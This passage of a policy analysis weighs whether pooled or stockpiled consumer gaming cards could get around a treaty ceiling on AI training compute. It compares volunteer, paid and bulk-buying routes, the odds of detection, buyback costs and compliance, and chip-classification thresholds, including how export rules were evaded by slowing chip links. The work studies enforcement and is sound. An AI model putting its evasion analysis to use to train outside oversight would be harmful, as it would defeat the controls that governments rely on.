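Someone would still have to gather up to 3,200 cards for a year-long run at the MIRI ceiling, or up to 3.2 million for a year-long run at the frontier. An organizer could ask owners to donate computing time, pay them for it, or buy cards and put them in one building.

Enough people have volunteered their cards for a training run at the ceiling, but not for a frontier run. Paying owners has attracted millions of cards, enough for either run if the cards had enough memory. Buying the cards is simpler than recruiting volunteers or paying owners, but it creates a large cluster that a treaty could forbid without involving households.

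### Volunteers

The largest volunteer computing project to date is Folding@home, which Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University started in 2000 to simulate how proteins fold. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* that the laboratory found a way to replace one very long simulation with many short, independent ones. Volunteers' otherwise idle computers ran the short simulations.

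About 30,000 devices were taking part in Folding@home in early 2020. After the project turned to the coronavirus, more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to its *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. By late June, more than 4 million devices had taken part at some point (Strait 2020, *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*).

Voelz and colleagues say that people's reasons for joining included scientific curiosity and a personal connection to one of the diseases, and that gamers and computer enthusiasts also liked the technical challenge and the points they earned. During the pandemic, many people felt helpless and welcomed a chance to do something.

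The usual figure for the project's peak speed, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, comes from its public statistics. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) gives 1.01 × 10^18, counting only machines active within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and assuming that each was slower than a card released before 2015. The public statistics used a longer window. AnandTech reported that an earlier figure of 1.5 × 10^18 covered every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days. The higher peak therefore probably includes many computers whose owners had already stopped contributing, while the lower one probably understates the cards' speed.

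Epoch AI uses the higher figure to estimate what a network of that size could train in 100 days:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra but 20 times the MIRI ceiling. The network would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days if slow connections didn't reduce its speed.

Folding@home would lose much of its computing power if it were used for training. Its computers contacted its servers only at the start and end of each piece of work, which took from tens of minutes to a few days, and they never needed one another's results, as they would in training. The volunteer-run sections of Pluralis-8B worked at about a fifth of their cards' rated speed. Epoch AI roughly estimates a sixfold penalty for spreading training across 10,000 computers, which would grow to about twelvefold at 280,000 if the same pattern continued.

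Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training speed, because the calculations are so different. In one respect the conversion underestimates modern cards, whose matrix units are much faster than the hardware of 2020. The table therefore adds two rows for the same number of GPUs drawn from today's gaming cards, one counting all 280,000 and the other only the 3% that would have 24 GB or more of memory.

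| Network | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^24 FLOP, no losses | At a fifth of rated speed | With the penalty for many computers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's public peak, 2020 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 5 days | 24 days | 9 months |
| 280,000 average gaming cards of today | 2.6 × 10^19 | 11 hours | 2 days | 26 days |
| The 8,400 of them with at least 24 GB | 2.5 × 10^18 | 5 days | 23 days | 4.5 months |

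A frontier run would take a thousand times as long. Even the 280,000 average cards would need more than a year at their full rated speed, and about six years at a fifth of it. Volunteers on the scale of Folding@home could therefore exceed the MIRI ceiling but not match GPT-6 Astra.

Volunteers would also have to keep contributing, and most of Folding@home's didn't. By late 2025 its speed was about a hundredth of its peak. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a 2025 discussion on the project's forum, one member recalled that people were enthusiastic for the first month and left when their power bills arrived. A card drawing 300 watts around the clock uses about $37 of electricity a month at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the explanation is plausible, though it rests on one person's memory.

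Another member estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 users had remained active since the pandemic surge ended, counting anyone who completed one piece of work a week. Many of them had old or slow hardware, but there were still roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many as the 3,200 people that a year-long run at the ceiling might need. A small, committed group like this is a more realistic model for a volunteer training run than the crowd of 2020.

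Folding@home also had help that an illegal project could not expect. When the rush of volunteers overloaded its servers, technology companies helped it add more. Strait lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and others among its supporters. Microsoft also donated computing in its own data centers, so households did not supply all of the project's peak computing power.

### Paid networks

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, shows how many GPUs people will run if they are paid to. Until September 15, 2022, it paid people called miners to run a repetitive calculation that secured its record of transactions, and most miners used GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), the network's speed on the last day equaled that of about 9.5 million RTX 3080s. Because many miners had slower cards, the actual number was probably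 closer to 20 million.

That is about 70 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak. Nvidia rates the RTX 3080's matrix units at 119 trillion FLOP/s, so 9.5 million of the cards would equal about 1.1 million H100s. They would finish a frontier training run in ten days at their rated speed, or in about seven weeks at a fifth of it. Epoch AI's penalty, extrapolated to millions of computers, would lengthen the seven weeks to around three years. The actual network would have done worse because many of its cards had no matrix units. The standard RTX 3080 also has only 10 GB of memory, too little for the methods developers have used with gaming cards so far.

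Many of these cards weren't in ordinary gaming PCs. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) found that many miners' machines had one or two GPUs, but that most of the network's speed came from machines with about six. Someone who puts six cards in one computer has bought them to make money. Ethereum's miners were therefore a mix of households and small investors, so the network's size is weaker evidence of how many gamers would rent out their only card.

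Miners responded quickly to changes in earnings. An RTX 3090 could earn about $2.80 a day before Ethereum stopped paying miners. Immediately afterward, Tom's Hardware measured about $0.65 a day from the best alternative on a popular mining service, less than the $0.80 a day that the card's electricity cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Mining another coin directly might have earned up to $1.35 a day.

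Some miners quit immediately. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) cited an estimate that 20–30% had shut down entirely. Others had already sold their cards, which helped push prices down. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that many cards had halved in price since the start of the year. When a network stops paying GPU owners, anyone who wants a large number of cards can therefore buy them cheaply.

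Other miners switched to different coins. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) estimates that at least 41% of Ethereum's computing power moved to other networks at the peak, and that 12% was still there more than five months later, although profitability had fallen almost tenfold. That 12% equals about 1.1 million RTX 3080s, roughly four times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its height. Some of the miners who stayed presumably had cheap electricity or hoped that the new coins would rise in value.

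Paying card owners Ethereum's old rate of $2.80 a day for a year would cost $3.3 million for a training run at the MIRI ceiling (3,200 cards) and $3.3 billion for one at the frontier (3.2 million cards). Owners might want more than that. An RTX 4090 running at full power uses $1.84 of electricity a day at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so $2.80 would leave its owner less than a dollar for wear, noise and not having the card in the evenings.

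Epoch AI uses Bitcoin to estimate how large a decentralized network could grow. It multiplies Bitcoin's speed, about 943 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, by an industry figure of $30 million per exahash per second, and concludes that miners have built nearly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the compute used for frontier models.

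This comparison shows how much people will invest when a network pays them, but it is weak evidence about gaming cards, because Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train a model. If investors spent $30 billion on RTX 5090s at the launch price, they would get 15 million cards, a third of all the desktop graphics cards shipped in 2025. Shops would run out of cards long before anyone trained a model.

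Paying strangers to train a model is also harder than paying them to mine. A network can safely pay miners it doesn't know because anyone can check their answers almost instantly. Scoring training contributions, as Covenant-72B did, takes computing power and can still leave room for cheating. Ethereum's miners were also paid in a coin they could sell openly on an exchange. Tom's Hardware notes that governments have more power over large exchanges than over miners, so an agreement that banned large training runs could also stop exchanges from trading a coin that paid for them.

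### Bulk buyers

A wealthy organization could buy its own cards. The most thorough study of this possibility is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It examines how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect if American rules kept the best data-center chips from them, using simulations of stockpiling through 2035 and interviews with experts in distributed computing. IAPS wrote it before OpenAI released GPT-5, so its forecasts about frontier AI are old.

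In the baseline scenario, buyers import cards legally and keep their purchases modest enough not to provoke stricter American rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed. In the massive investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and treats it as an upper limit. The third scenario assumes that better enforcement reduces the number of cards buyers can get legally, so they have to obtain some through illegal trade.

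IAPS concludes that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs, and IAPS estimates that they offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. However, it expects a data-center GPU to train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards also have practical problems, such as awkward shapes, unsuitable driver software and no manufacturer support, but IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

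Such a stock could quickly supply enough computation to reproduce GPT-4, and within five years it could supply the amount IAPS expected for GPT-5. It would still fall short of the frontier, and would provide at most a fifth of the computing power IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. The size of the effort would therefore depend mainly on what other chips were available. If China could make plenty of good chips, buyers would have little reason to collect gaming cards except in the short term.

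Both of those reassuring findings would be weaker under a retirement program. The stock falls behind in the IAPS forecast because the frontier keeps advancing, but a worldwide halt would stop that advance. Given the threefold speed difference, 300,000 gaming cards would match 100,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about four months. If China's own AI chips were in storage or destroyed, gaming cards would no longer be a minor addition to them. A government that wanted to cheat would have a much stronger reason to collect cards than the Chinese buyers in the study had.

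Some groups have already collected cards on a small scale. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild American gaming cards for AI, replacing their memory chips with higher-capacity ones or reshaping the cards to fit in data-center machines. Resellers have also reportedly stockpiled cards. IAPS judges that Chinese users probably run small and moderate AI workloads on these cards.

Rebuilding a gaming card can add memory, and too little memory is the card's worst weakness for training. The RTX 4090's 24 GB limit is partly a commercial choice, since Nvidia sells the same chip with more memory as the L40, and a skilled workshop may be able to raise it. The workshop can't easily add the direct link between chips that an H100 has. Rebuilt cards are therefore better suited to running finished models, or to training in one building over fast cables, than their original specifications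 suggest, but they remain poor substitutes for H100s in a frontier training run.

Collecting enough cards would take large purchases and large sites. The 300,000 cards in the example above would cost about $480 million at the RTX 4090's launch price and draw 135 megawatts before cooling. If 3% of new desktop cards have 24 GB or more, the order would take about a fifth of a year's supply of such cards. For data-center chips, Transformer reported that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, said only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train frontier models, even across several sites, and that governments could easily track those companies' chip purchases. Gaming cards are harder to track because they pass through many shops and resellers, but few customers want thousands of them.

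The MIRI draft's cluster threshold, equal to 48 RTX 4090s, would already cover a warehouse full of gaming cards. A government could enforce it there without requiring anything of a family with one gaming PC.

The harder case is a buyer just above the threshold. On the draft's assumptions, 96 RTX 4090s would reach the ceiling in about a year. They would cost about $154,000 at launch prices and draw 43 kilowatts, which a small commercial building could supply. Real training would be less efficient, so the buyer might need a few hundred cards. Buying them would still be much easier than recruiting 3,200 strangers, so anyone with the money who wanted to break the ceiling would probably do that instead. Collecting cards from households would hinder this buyer only by reducing the supply of used ones. Limits on how many cards a shop or reseller may sell to one customer would restrict such purchases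 directly, and IAPS already recommends that manufacturers more closely check buyers who may be supplying data centers.

### Motives and visibility under a ban

The people with the strongest interest in pooling cards today want AI that large companies don't control. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, led by Nous Research with $50 million. The startups say they want to build open models that contributors own together and that can compete with the leading companies' models. A ban might make some of their supporters more determined, but it would also cut off most of the startups' investment, because a company can't easily sell a model that it was illegal to train.

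Frontier AI companies have little reason to train over the internet, and Epoch AI expects them to ignore it because they can afford more efficient data centers. After a retirement program they would lose those data centers, but governments would know who they were and could watch them closely. A government that wanted to cheat would probably prefer hidden accelerators or a secret stock of gaming cards, because a few hundred employees are easier to control than thousands of volunteers.

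Recruiting enough card owners for a frontier run could hardly go unnoticed. Even without the penalty for adding computers, the run would need about 9% of all gaming cards with at least 24 GB. Folding@home reached 280,000 GPUs of every kind, with worldwide publicity and a pandemic to motivate people. Ethereum drew far more, but it was widely known. Its mining used about 0.2% of the world's electricity, according to Tom's Hardware, and gamers complained for years about its effect on graphics card prices.

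A run at the MIRI ceiling could be much less conspicuous. The risk for its organizer is that somebody talks. Suppose that each participant has one chance in a thousand of telling the authorities during the year, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody does is then:

0.999^3,200 ≈ 4%

With 530 participants, the number needed if adding computers caused no further losses, the chance rises to about 59%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and a group of committed friends would be more discreet than a crowd of strangers. Even so, better training methods would make the project harder to detect as well as faster, because fewer people would have to keep the secret.

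Pluralis-8B depended on 44 machines that the company controlled. The authorities could stop a run like that by shutting down such machines, without finding every participant or taking the volunteers' cards.

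## What collecting cards from households would cost

Governments could afford to buy the world's gaming cards for roughly $100 billion, about what buyers spent on data-center GPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Getting owners to hand the cards over would be much harder. In the best-studied gun buyback, owners gave up somewhere between 40% and 80% of the banned guns, and far more people own gaming PCs than owned those guns.

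### The purchase bill

A buyback normally pays owners the second-hand price. The table applies three sets of prices to the low, middle and high estimates of how many cards are in use. The prices are rough assumptions, based on launch prices and the likely age of the cards in each group.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern gaming cards | 120 million | 200 million | 280 million |
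| Price, 8 GB or less | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Price, 10–12 GB | $175 | $250 | $400 |
| Price, 16 GB | $350 | $500 | $700 |
| Price, 24 GB or more | $1,000 | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the graphics hardware | $20 billion | $55 billion | $127 billion |
| Extra cost of whole laptops | $12 billion | $30 billion | $54 billion |
| Total | $32 billion | $85 billion | $181 billion |

Laptops have their own row in the table because manufacturers usually solder a laptop's graphics chip to its main board, so a government would have to buy the whole machine. The assumed extra cost is $300 to $500 per laptop.

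The middle estimate for collecting gaming cards is about a sixth of what a year's data-center GPUs would cost. At the third quarter's pace and $33,000 each, the low end of the price range for a GB200, those GPUs would cost about $500 billion, excluding buildings and power. Paying owners double the second-hand price to encourage them to hand in their cards would raise the cost of collection to about a third of that amount.

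A buyback limited to cards with at least 24 GB of memory would be far cheaper, at about $8 billion in the middle case. Only these cards could have joined the Pluralis-8B run.

Handling the cards would add to the cost. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), Australia spent about A$57 million running its buyback of 640,000 guns, or A$89 a gun. That is about US$130 in today's money, and at that rate 200 million cards would cost $26 billion to handle. New Zealand's 2019 buyback cost more per gun to run. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview* puts its administration at up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the budget, for 61,332 guns. At that rate, about US$370 a gun, handling the cards would cost almost as much as buying them.

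New Zealand spent much of the money on security. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* describes collection events that typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors, including armed officers and people who checked the guns for ammunition. The 605 events handled about 60 transactions each. At that pace, collecting 200 million cards would take more than three million events.

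Computer shops could do most of the work, since accepting graphics cards doesn't require armed guards. New Zealand paid gun dealers NZ$50, about US$33, for each application they handled. Paying the same fee for every gaming card would cost about $7 billion. Crushing the cards would be cheap, but certifying the destruction of 200 million of them, as the MIRI draft would require, might be expensive.

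### How many owners would comply

Australia began its gun buyback after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. Governments banned self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and paid owners the market price, about A$500 a gun. Owners handed in 643,726 guns, about a fifth of all the guns in the country (Reuter and Mouzos 2003, *Australia*). Nobody knew how many guns of the banned types there had been, so estimates of compliance range from 40% to 80%. Tasmania's police estimated 90% compliance in their state. In New South Wales and Queensland, where shooters' groups had more political influence, compliance may have been only 50%.

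New Zealand's 2019 gun ban shows how much a register helps. After the Christchurch mosque shootings that March, parliament banned most semi-automatic guns. The police had records of up to 15,037 military-style weapons that needed a special permit. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 of these and another 4,211 cases were in progress, so the police could account for about 95%. They had no records of most of the other banned guns, and their estimates of the total number of banned guns ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. The 61,332 guns that owners handed in or had modified could therefore be nearly all of them or about a quarter.

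Canada's recent buyback went worse. Owners had to give up their banned guns whether or not they took the money. Between January and March 2026, 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) reports that officials had set aside almost C$250 million for about 136,000 guns.

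Some declared guns also went uncollected. PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), an assessment by a group that campaigns for gun control, says that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan kept the program out of those provinces and left about 8,600 declared guns uncollected. The government has not published the final number collected. For people who kept their guns, it has extended the amnesty until after a Supreme Court ruling expected in 2027.

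The most successful collection of consumer electronics was Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. The recall covered about 1.9 million phones in the United States, and owners could choose a refund or a replacement, according to *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) from the CPSC, the American product safety regulator. CPSC chairman Elliot Kaye wrote in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017) that 97% of the phones had been returned by January 2017, but that many of the agency's roughly 400 recalls a year get a dangerously low response.

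Most owners returned their phones before Samsung's software updates, so the updates can't explain most of the 97% return rate. Weiss (2016) reported that nearly 85% of the phones had already come back by November 4, when Samsung announced an update that limited charging to 60%. Samsung put the figure at more than 93% in December, before it released a second update that stopped the phones from charging at all. The second update can explain at most the last four percentage points.

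| Collection | Share of the target | Records of who owned what | Danger to the owner | What the owner got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 40–80% | some states | low | market price |
| New Zealand, 2019: recorded guns | about 95% accounted for | yes | low | price list, or a permit to keep the gun |
| New Zealand, 2019: all banned guns | 26% to nearly all | mostly none | low | price list, modification or a permit |
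| Canada, 2026 | at most about half | licenses for owners | low | compensation |
| Galaxy Note 7, US, 2016–17 | 97% | held partly by phone carriers | fire | refund or another phone |
| Gaming cards | unknown | scattered sales records | none | probably cash |

Samsung's Note 7 recall worked because the phone could burn its owner and because owners could exchange it for a phone that did the same things. A gaming card is dangerous only if somebody combines it with many others, and a retirement program that collected gaming cards could not offer equally fast ones in exchange. Unless engineers designed cards that run games well and AI badly, the best substitute would be integrated graphics or a game-streaming service.

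A collection program would also have no register of who owns gaming cards. Manufacturers have serial numbers and shops have some sales records, but cards become hard to trace once they are resold or built into custom PCs. Online game stores might be able to identify the cards in their customers' machines and refuse to serve those customers. That would put pressure on people who play games, but little on someone who keeps a card to train AI models and doesn't need the store.

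Compliance would therefore probably fall within the 50–80% range of the gun buybacks if governments paid generously. It could be lower, because owners of banned guns risked prison, with a maximum of 14 years in New South Wales, and governments seem unlikely to set similar penalties for keeping a graphics card. Even for guns, the courts were lenient. Reuter and Mouzos cite a study in which only 11 of 284 people whose main offense was having a gun without a license went to prison. The maximum sentence for that offense was two years.

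Governments would also have to end sales of new cards before starting, or owners would spend their compensation on replacements. Australia had an advantage in its gun buyback because it has no land borders and annual imports were only 1–2% of the guns already in the country. Annual shipments of gaming cards, by contrast, equal more than a third of the modern cards in use.

### What would stay in homes

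The next table uses the middle estimate and assumes that owners of fast and slow cards are equally likely to comply. The usable speed is what remains after the losses from pooling. Its higher figure assumes the fivefold loss that Pluralis's volunteers had, and the lower one also applies Epoch AI's sixfold penalty. The last two columns show what share of the remaining cards with at least 24 GB a one-year run would need.

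| Owners who comply | Rated speed left (million H100-equivalents) | Usable speed left (million H100-equivalents) | Cards left with at least 24 GB | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.6–3.8 | 6 million | 0.01–0.05% | 9–53% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 0.3–1.9 | 3 million | 0.02–0.1% | 18–107% |
| 80% | 3.8 | 0.13–0.76 | 1.2 million | 0.04–0.3% | 44–270% |
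| 95% | 0.95 | 0.03–0.19 | 300,000 | 0.2–1.1% | 180–1,070% |

Slow connections already reduce the usable computing power of household cards by more than a typical buyback would. To match the fivefold loss that Pluralis's volunteers had, a government would have to collect 80% of all cards. Matching the full 30-fold loss would take about 97%, a larger share than any of the gun buybacks collected.

However, the two losses multiply, which matters most for a frontier run. If 95% of the cards were gone, too few with enough memory would remain to finish 10^27 FLOP in a year. But even without a collection, an organizer could hardly recruit enough owners for such a run in secret.

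With 95% compliance, households would still have about a hundred times as many cards as a run at the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs on the higher estimate. Governments would have to collect 99.95% of cards with 24 GB to leave fewer than 3,200. But even partial collection would make it harder to recruit owners. An organizer who could persuade one owner in a thousand would have 6,000 cards today but only 300 after a 95% collection, too few for a one-year run on either estimate.

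That calculation favors the buyback, because the people who kept their cards would not be a random sample. They would already have broken one law, which might make them easier for an organizer to recruit, and they would be more likely to own fast cards that they used for AI. Reuter and Mouzos subtitled their study "A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns", and they cite research on American buybacks in which people handed in many old guns of unusual calibers but few of the pistols that young offenders preferred.

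A flat payment for each card would have the same effect, bringing in old, unused cards that nobody counted in the installed base. The government could report collecting many cards without much reducing the computing power in homes. It could avoid this by paying according to matrix speed and memory, as the prices above roughly do, but it would then spend the most on the owners least willing to sell.

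### Who would object

About 936 million people play games on PCs, according to Newzoo figures compiled by VoxBooster, a maker of voice software. Most of them don't have a modern gaming card, since there are only about 200 million. VoxBooster also reports that about 35% of American households have a gaming PC, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made. If that is roughly right, a ban would affect a much larger share of households than Australia's gun ban did. A 1997 survey found guns in about 14% of Australian homes, and most gun owners could keep at least some of their guns.

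Video editors use gaming cards to process footage, designers to render buildings and products, and scientists to run simulations at home or in small laboratories. A fair program would let some of these people keep their cards. In New Zealand's gun buyback, owners filed 1,750 applications to keep banned guns for purposes such as pest control and museum display, paying NZ$204 for each. Two months after the deadline, the police had yet to decide 1,022 of them. At the same rate, owners of gaming cards would file nearly six million applications. The applicants would mostly be professionals with the fastest cards, so exempting them would remove much of the benefit of the collection.

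The most intrusive step would be finding the cards that owners kept. If 95% of owners complied, 10 million cards would remain. Police who knew which homes had once had a card, but not which owners had complied, would have to search about 20 homes to find one. A register would reduce the searching, but owners would have to trust the government with it, and a leak could show burglars which homes had $2,000 graphics cards. During New Zealand's gun buyback, an unauthorized software change gave dealers potential access to other owners' details, and one dealer viewed them.

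People who build their own PCs already distrust much milder proposals. Plan A would leave existing consumer hardware alone. Yet one reader of Astral Codex Ten counted about 250 posts on a related forum about whether it would stop people building gaming PCs, and roughly one pointing out that it wouldn't affect consumer graphics cards. Another reader, who builds home computers from cheap old server parts, would accept limits only on machines too powerful to run from an ordinary household socket. These are the views of a few dozen enthusiasts, so they are weak evidence about gamers in general. But they show how readily people assume that controls on AI chips will reach their own computers, and a program that collected gaming cards would make that assumption correct.

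The shortages of 2025 and 2026 have affected whole PCs as well as graphics cards, and VoxBooster cites a forecast from the market research firm IDC that PC shipments will fall by up to 11.3% in 2026. Gamers who blame AI companies for expensive cards could support a program that took only accelerators, since it would probably make their next card cheaper. Taking their cards too would turn these potential allies into opponents.

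Polls are little help in judging how strong the opposition would be. Pollsters tend to ask whether governments should slow AI down or regulate the companies, and they don't seem to have asked people whether they would give up their own hardware. Without such polls, the best guide is again Australia. In 1997, 56% of Australians strongly favored the new gun laws, but the laws also drove owners to organize. Membership of the largest shooters' association grew from 42,000 in April 1996 to about 115,000 in early 2002.

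### Whether gamers could sink an agreement

Adding gaming cards to an agreement that already lacks political support would let its opponents mobilize many more people. The United States would have to join, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block it.

Whether collecting the cards is worth that risk depends on how much protection it adds:

chance of passing with collection × protection with collection > chance of passing without it × protection without it

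Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement exempting gaming cards would remove 90% of the danger from secret training, and one that collected them would remove 95%. Collecting the cards would then be worthwhile only if it cut the agreement's chance of passing by less than about a twentieth, for example from 20% to no lower than 19%. The pooling losses and likely compliance rates both suggest that the added protection would be small, so very little opposition would outweigh it.

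Supporters of collection can reply that disasters change politics. Australian governments agreed on stricter gun laws within two weeks of the Port Arthur shooting, and New Zealand's parliament passed its own within four weeks of the Christchurch shootings. Both laws might have looked politically impossible beforehand. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people could change what voters would accept far more than either attack did.

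Fear can get laws passed quickly, as this reply says, but it doesn't reliably get them carried out. Australia began another gun buyback after a mass shooting at Bondi Beach, Sydney, in December 2025. Every state and territory had joined the 1996 buyback, but only two of the eight joined this one, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Some others set up their own programs. In the first month, owners in New South Wales surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in 8,946 more. In Canada, Wilson's *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026), written for a national gun owners' group, urged owners who had already declared their guns to pull out of the buyback.

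After a shooting, people want to ban the kind of gun the killer used. An AI disaster would most likely come from a company's data center, so public anger would fall on accelerators and the companies that own them. Gaming cards would attract the same anger only if a group had used them to cause the disaster. Governments could then add the cards to an existing agreement with much less resistance than they would face today. The remaining argument for including them from the start, made by Peter Barnett, is that the first clear warning might come too late.

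## Thresholds that would exempt gaming cards, and how long they would hold

A program that exempts gaming cards has to define them in law. High-bandwidth memory, fast links between chips, and sale for data centers each correctly separate today's gaming cards from accelerators. Speed, the measure most proposals rely on, does not, because the RTX 4090 has a higher speed score than the A100, the data-center chip that came before the H100.

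The larger difficulty is that any fixed limit would protect less as AI methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single RTX 4090 in about three and a half years to give the same protection.

### Seven machines and eight lines

The table gives measurements for seven machines. The DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI developers. The Mac Studio is Apple's most powerful desktop, here with the M3 Ultra chip. The speeds of the Spark and the Mac are estimates. Speed per area, which American rules call performance density, is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters.

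| Machine | TPP | TPP per mm² | Memory | Direct chip-to-chip link | Number as fast as 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 800 | 3.0 | 12 GB | none | 311 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 8.7 | 24 GB | none | 48 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | 32 GB | none | 38 |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | no reliable figure | 128 GB | none | 127 |
| Mac Studio | 900 | about 1 | up to 512 GB | none | about 570 |
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 6.0 | 40 or 80 GB, high-bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 51 |
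| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 80 GB, high-bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 16 |

A good threshold would cover the A100 and H100 and exempt the three gaming cards and the Mac. The Spark could reasonably be covered or exempted, since Nvidia built it for AI but not for data centers. The TPP threshold of 4,800 and the thresholds for density and links come from American export rules. The other numbers are illustrative.

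| Line | Wrongly catches | Wrongly misses | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | nothing | exempt |
| TPP of 7,000 or more | nothing | A100 | exempt |
| Density of 5.92 or more, with TPP of at least 1,600 | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | nothing | unclear |
| 48 GB of memory or more | Mac Studio | the 40 GB A100 | caught |
| High-bandwidth memory | nothing | nothing | exempt |
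| Direct links of 600 GB/s or more | nothing | nothing | exempt |
| Designed or marketed for data centers | nothing | nothing | exempt |
| Total speed above 16 H100s | nothing, unless someone owns dozens of cards | small sets of accelerators, on purpose | exempt |

No speed limit separates all the gaming cards in the sample from all the AI chips, because the two fastest gaming cards score higher than the A100. A government couldn't solve this by having Nvidia remove the matrix units from gaming cards and then setting a very low limit. The TPP formula multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, and a 5090's shaders perform 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so the card would still score about 3,400. To meet a lower limit, Nvidia would have to slow down the shaders, which draw the picture.

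Density has the same fault as speed, and manufacturers can lower it by using a larger chip than they need. Nvidia's H20, a data-center chip made for China, is as large as the H100 but has most of its speed disabled, so its density is about 3.

A memory threshold would cover different machines than a TPP threshold. The Mac can hold a much bigger model than any gaming card but has about a sixth of the 4090's TPP, so a memory threshold makes more sense for a program meant to limit running finished models than for one meant to limit training.

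The three thresholds with no errors are easy to evade in new products. A company can put ordinary memory on a data-center chip, slow the links a little or change the advertising. It can't do this for chips it has already sold, because their data sheets are already published. For existing chips, a retirement program could therefore publish a list of product names, as Epoch AI does when it counts accelerators. The list would have to separate cards that use the same underlying chip, such as the L40 and the RTX 4090. Evasion would matter mainly for chips made after the program began, and a program that controls the factories could block their production.

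### The American export rules

The United States has been trying to tell gaming cards from AI chips since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China. The original rule covered a chip only if it was fast and had links of at least 600 GB/s, so it did not cover the RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links. According to Burke and Benson's timeline of the controls for the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, Nvidia had the A800, a version of the A100 for China, in production before the end of the year, and a similar version of the H100, the H800, by March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Nvidia later said that DeepSeek had acquired them lawfully. Scher and colleagues put that training run at three times the MIRI ceiling. So the threshold that best separates gaming cards from accelerators also let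 through chips good enough to train a strong model.

The government dropped the link test in October 2023. The replacement rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. The RTX 4090 was about 10% over that limit, so the rule covered it. The rule also covers slower data-center chips that are dense enough, a test meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips.

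Officials didn't want to ban gaming cards outright. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes an exemption for chips with consumer uses. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 need no permission. Faster ones can go to China under a license exception set out in *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The November 2024 version requires the exporter to notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping, state the chip's TPP and density, and send a data sheet or other document showing how the company designed and marketed the product. The bureau can then demand a license. Data-center chips above the main threshold can't use the exception, so two cards with the same silicon can face different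 rules depending on how Nvidia sells them.

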